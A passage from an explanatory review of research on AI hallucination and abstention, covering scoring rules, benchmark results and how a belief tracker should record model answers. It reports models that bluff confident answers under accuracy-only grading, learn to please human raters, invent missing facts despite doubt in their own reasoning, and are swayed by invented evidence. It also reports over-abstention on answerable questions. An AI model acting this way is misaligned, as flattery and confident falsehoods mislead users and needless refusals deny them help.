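| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

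Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose printing such a rule in every test question, so that the model knows what a mistake costs. (Their preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

Penalty scoring treats "I don't know" as a safe answer but never as the right one. In a three-way question about given premises, UNKNOWN may be the right answer and earn the full point, so a model that can't work out whether the premises settle W has no safe option. If its credences are 0.45 for YES, 0.15 for NO and 0.40 for UNKNOWN, its best guess is YES, but every label is more likely to be wrong than right and so risks a penalty. Penalty scoring would need a fourth answer, such as "can't tell", which the tracker would also record as nothing.

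### Do ordinary tests reward guessing?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep hallucinating partly because of how people grade them. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining never scores better than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that replaces bad guesses with abstentions appears to do nothing or to make the model worse.

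Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple check on four models, using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below are derived from the reported scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

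| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

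With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the check raised every model's score, even though the prompt didn't mention the penalty. Announcing the penalty without the check also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helps when the prompt announces no penalty. But in that condition they told the model to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so this result concerns a different method.

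### Is grading really the cause?

The mathematical point about guessing is beyond dispute, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the grading causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire on how reliable users find language models, lists two complementary explanations. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches models to please them. The other is a proof that no language model can match every computable function on all inputs, which would make some hallucination unavoidable.

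The second explanation is less of a threat than it sounds. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. In the proof, a hallucination is any mismatch with the correct output, so that program's abstentions presumably count as hallucinations too.

The effects of human ratings and of grading are hard to separate. All four developers in the SimpleQA test face much the same benchmarks, so something other than public grading must explain why Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on almost none.

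Better incentives may also be less effective than the argument suggests. Zhang and colleagues studied TruthRL, a training method that rewards a model with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When they retrained models with different rewards for abstaining, coverage barely changed. The method lowered risk mainly because the trained models gave better answers. On average, 84.3 per cent of the answers that TruthRL withheld would have been wrong. Withholding the original model's answers when their meaning varied across repeated samples did just as well, at 84.6 per cent. A cutoff on the model's output probabilities reached only 59.5 per cent.

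Announcing a penalty also can't help a model that misjudges its chances of answering correctly. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models in the SimpleQA test scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that, outside a test, users rarely state how confident they want the model to be.

### Does training to reason help?

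*AbstentionBench* covers the widest range of cases. It combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and has more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. For example, one question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight isn't given. The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Model size made almost no difference to recall among the 20 models tested.

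On the benchmark, two models trained in step-by-step reasoning had 24 per cent lower recall on average than the ordinary versions they came from. When information was missing, these models often invented it. Some gave a definite final answer even though their written reasoning expressed doubt. A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made abstention worse.

The comparison rests on only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, both from early 2025. A language model judged the responses, and it was right in 88 per cent of the cases that people checked. The main score is recall, so a model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score, but according to the paper, unnecessary abstentions were generally uncommon.

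### Announcing the payoffs

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt alone can improve abstention. Their prompt includes a request for a confidence score, some principles of honesty, and a scoring rule: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7.

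After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess anyway. This shows whether the abstention avoided a mistake or withheld a right answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates and the announced payoffs.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong when answering | Withheld guesses that were wrong | Average payoff |
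|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | few cases | −0.05 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 64% | 0.45 |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 81% | 0.37 |
| Announced payoffs and principles | 56% | 36% | 80% | 0.34 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | none | about half | 0.40 |

The prompt clearly changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour, and four in five of its abstentions avoided a mistake. But only 64 per cent of its answers were right, below the 70 per cent needed to break even under the payoffs it was told about, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining. With the simpler instruction to admit uncertainty, the model scored higher still, although it withheld about half of the answers it would have got right.

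Results differed on other models. The simple instruction made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8 per cent of questions, which is useless. At separating right from wrong answers, Zong and colleagues' prompt scored an average of 28.7 per cent higher across three models than a cutoff on stated confidence at the same coverage. For GPT-5 mini, the cutoff was slightly better. Of the prompt's three parts, the announced reward for abstaining had the largest effect.

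### Removing the right answer

Most of these results concern models that developers have since replaced. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight newer ones, including ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question has two versions. The first offers the right answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". The second replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining is correct. Every model answered each version three times at high reasoning effort. The last column is approximate and was calculated from the reported scores.

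| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer absent | Right when answering, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
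| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. After correction for testing eight models, the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. For most of these models, an abstention is therefore much better evidence of the model's general tendency to abstain than of whether a right answer was available.

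Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false. This seems harsh for Astra, which answered only 37 per cent of that version's questions but got about 92 per cent of those answers right. It may have abstained on the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Its behaviour in the second version is harder to defend, because removing the right answer raised its abstentions by 11 points but its wrong answers by about 23. Its knowledge was often enough to pick the right option but apparently not enough to reject the others once that option was gone. A multiple-choice question encourages this mistake because the model can choose the most plausible option without judging whether it is true. A belief tracker would query the model about each option separately, so the model could answer NO to all of them.

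The questions may contain errors, because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed a sample. Wilcox and colleagues also used only one prompt, so other wordings might give different rates.

### Invented evidence

Some questions have answers that nobody can know yet. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a directional forecast, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Models made a forecast 6.5 per cent of the time when given only the question, and 54.0 per cent of the time when given a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

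In a separate test, a panel of invented numbers raised the forecast rate almost as much as a real one. The rate was 24.5 per cent with no panel, 37.6 per cent with a real panel and 36.8 per cent with an invented one. The models could decline to forecast when Aggarwal first asked them whether the outcome was knowable. They said no 90 per cent of the time, and made a forecast in only 0.4 per cent of those cases.

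Most of the "commitments" were very weak, however. Aggarwal counts any forecast, including a 52 per cent chance that the price will rise, which is a sensible answer. If we count only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50 per cent, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0 to 7.5 per cent. Three models accounted for most of the effect, while four never made a forecast with any panel. In pilot runs, an explicit "unknowable" option suppressed the effect, so it may be much smaller in a three-way question.

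In belief tracking, a model may wrongly change an UNKNOWN to YES because the file has become longer. A solver with a translation of the file can catch this error. For example, a panel of past prices doesn't entail a future price, whether the numbers are real or invented, so the correct label stays UNKNOWN.

### The same score, a different record

All these benchmarks score answers item by item. Suppose a firm made five shipments, each subject to the rule that if it left on Monday, it arrived by Wednesday. We ask a model ten questions, two per shipment, about whether it left on Monday and whether it arrived by Wednesday. According to the delivery records, which the model can't see, all five did both, so the true answer is always YES.

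Ann and Ben, two models, both answer UNKNOWN to the two questions about shipment 5. They differ on shipments 1 and 2:

| Question | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Did shipment 1 leave on Monday? | YES | NO |
| Did shipment 1 arrive by Wednesday? | NO | NO |
| Did shipment 2 leave on Monday? | YES | YES |
| Did shipment 2 arrive by Wednesday? | NO | YES |

Both answer YES to the four questions about shipments 3 and 4. Each model therefore has six right answers, two wrong ones and two UNKNOWNs, so both have the same accuracy, coverage and risk. They also have the same penalty score with t = 0.75, which is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0. But Ann's answers break two of the rules, while Ben's break none, because they describe a first shipment that left late and arrived late.

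Scoring the whole set for consistency would rank Ben above Ann. It can also produce absurd rankings, as two more models show:

| Model | Right | Wrong | UNKNOWN | Penalty score | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | contradiction |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | satisfiable |
| Cat: NO to every question | 0 | 10 | 0 | −30 | satisfiable |
| Dan: one NO, to whether shipment 1 arrived by Wednesday | 9 | 1 | 0 | 6 | contradiction |

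Accuracy and consistency scores can't replace each other. Cat gets every answer wrong, but the answers are perfectly consistent. Dan gets only one answer in ten wrong, and that mistake is enough that the answers cannot all be true together.

Contradictions can also reveal errors, a benefit that a consistency score doesn't show. Without the delivery records, a solver can detect that Ann has made a mistake about shipment 1 and another about shipment 2, but it can't detect Ben's mistakes from his answers. Ann's record may therefore be more useful for finding errors, though anyone who wants to draw conclusions from several of her answers at once has to resolve the contradictions first.

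Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested whether inconsistent answers are a sign of error. They asked models questions that need several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They asked each question both directly and as a series of smaller questions, and had the model abstain if the two final answers differed. This method detected wrong answers better than standard measures of uncertainty across nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

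One of their measures overstates how well consistency indicates a right answer. It divides the number of right answers that survive the comparison by the number that don't, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it exceeds 50 in some tests. This shows that right answers are usually stable, but wrong answers could be just as stable. A model that repeated all its answers, right and wrong, would have an infinite score, even though agreement wouldn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The share of consistent answers that are right is more useful to someone reading a record.

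### Which abstentions belong in a belief record?

A question-answering benchmark can count very different responses as abstentions because it only asks whether the model held back. A belief tracker has to decide what each response commits the model to. Two kinds carry over directly:

- Missing information. If the file gives a dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, "Does the dog need 50 mg?" is underdetermined. The tracker records no literal and asks again when someone adds the weight.
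- Lack of knowledge. If the model doesn't know who won an election, or the result may have changed since its training, it should affirm neither answer. The tracker again records no literal, but it must not conclude that the question has no answer.

Questions about the future behave like the second kind until the event happens, except that no search can settle them earlier.

Suppose someone asks a question with a false premise, such as "Why did the Monday shipment arrive late?", and the model replies that no shipment left on Monday. *AbstentionBench* would count this as a successful abstention because the model didn't give a reason for the delay. But the model has made a definite claim, so the tracker should record ¬M, where M is the statement that a shipment left on Monday. Otherwise, the tracker would find no contradiction if the model later reversed itself and answered YES to M.

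Refusals on policy grounds aren't equivalent to UNKNOWN either. If a model declines to discuss a customer's payments, the refusal doesn't indicate that a payment is in doubt. The no-literal rule still gives the right record for a first answer, since a refusal affirms nothing. But the retraction rule, which deletes an earlier YES when the model later answers UNKNOWN, would give the wrong record. Refusing to discuss P doesn't withdraw an earlier affirmation of it. The tracker should log the refusal as "no usable answer" and leave the earlier entry unchanged.

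Other abstentions occur because the question is too vague or ambiguous for a belief record. The answer to "Was the delivery good?" depends on the customer's standards, and "Did it arrive?" is unclear if the file mentions two parcels. Someone has to replace each question with a definite proposition before YES, NO or UNKNOWN can mean anything.
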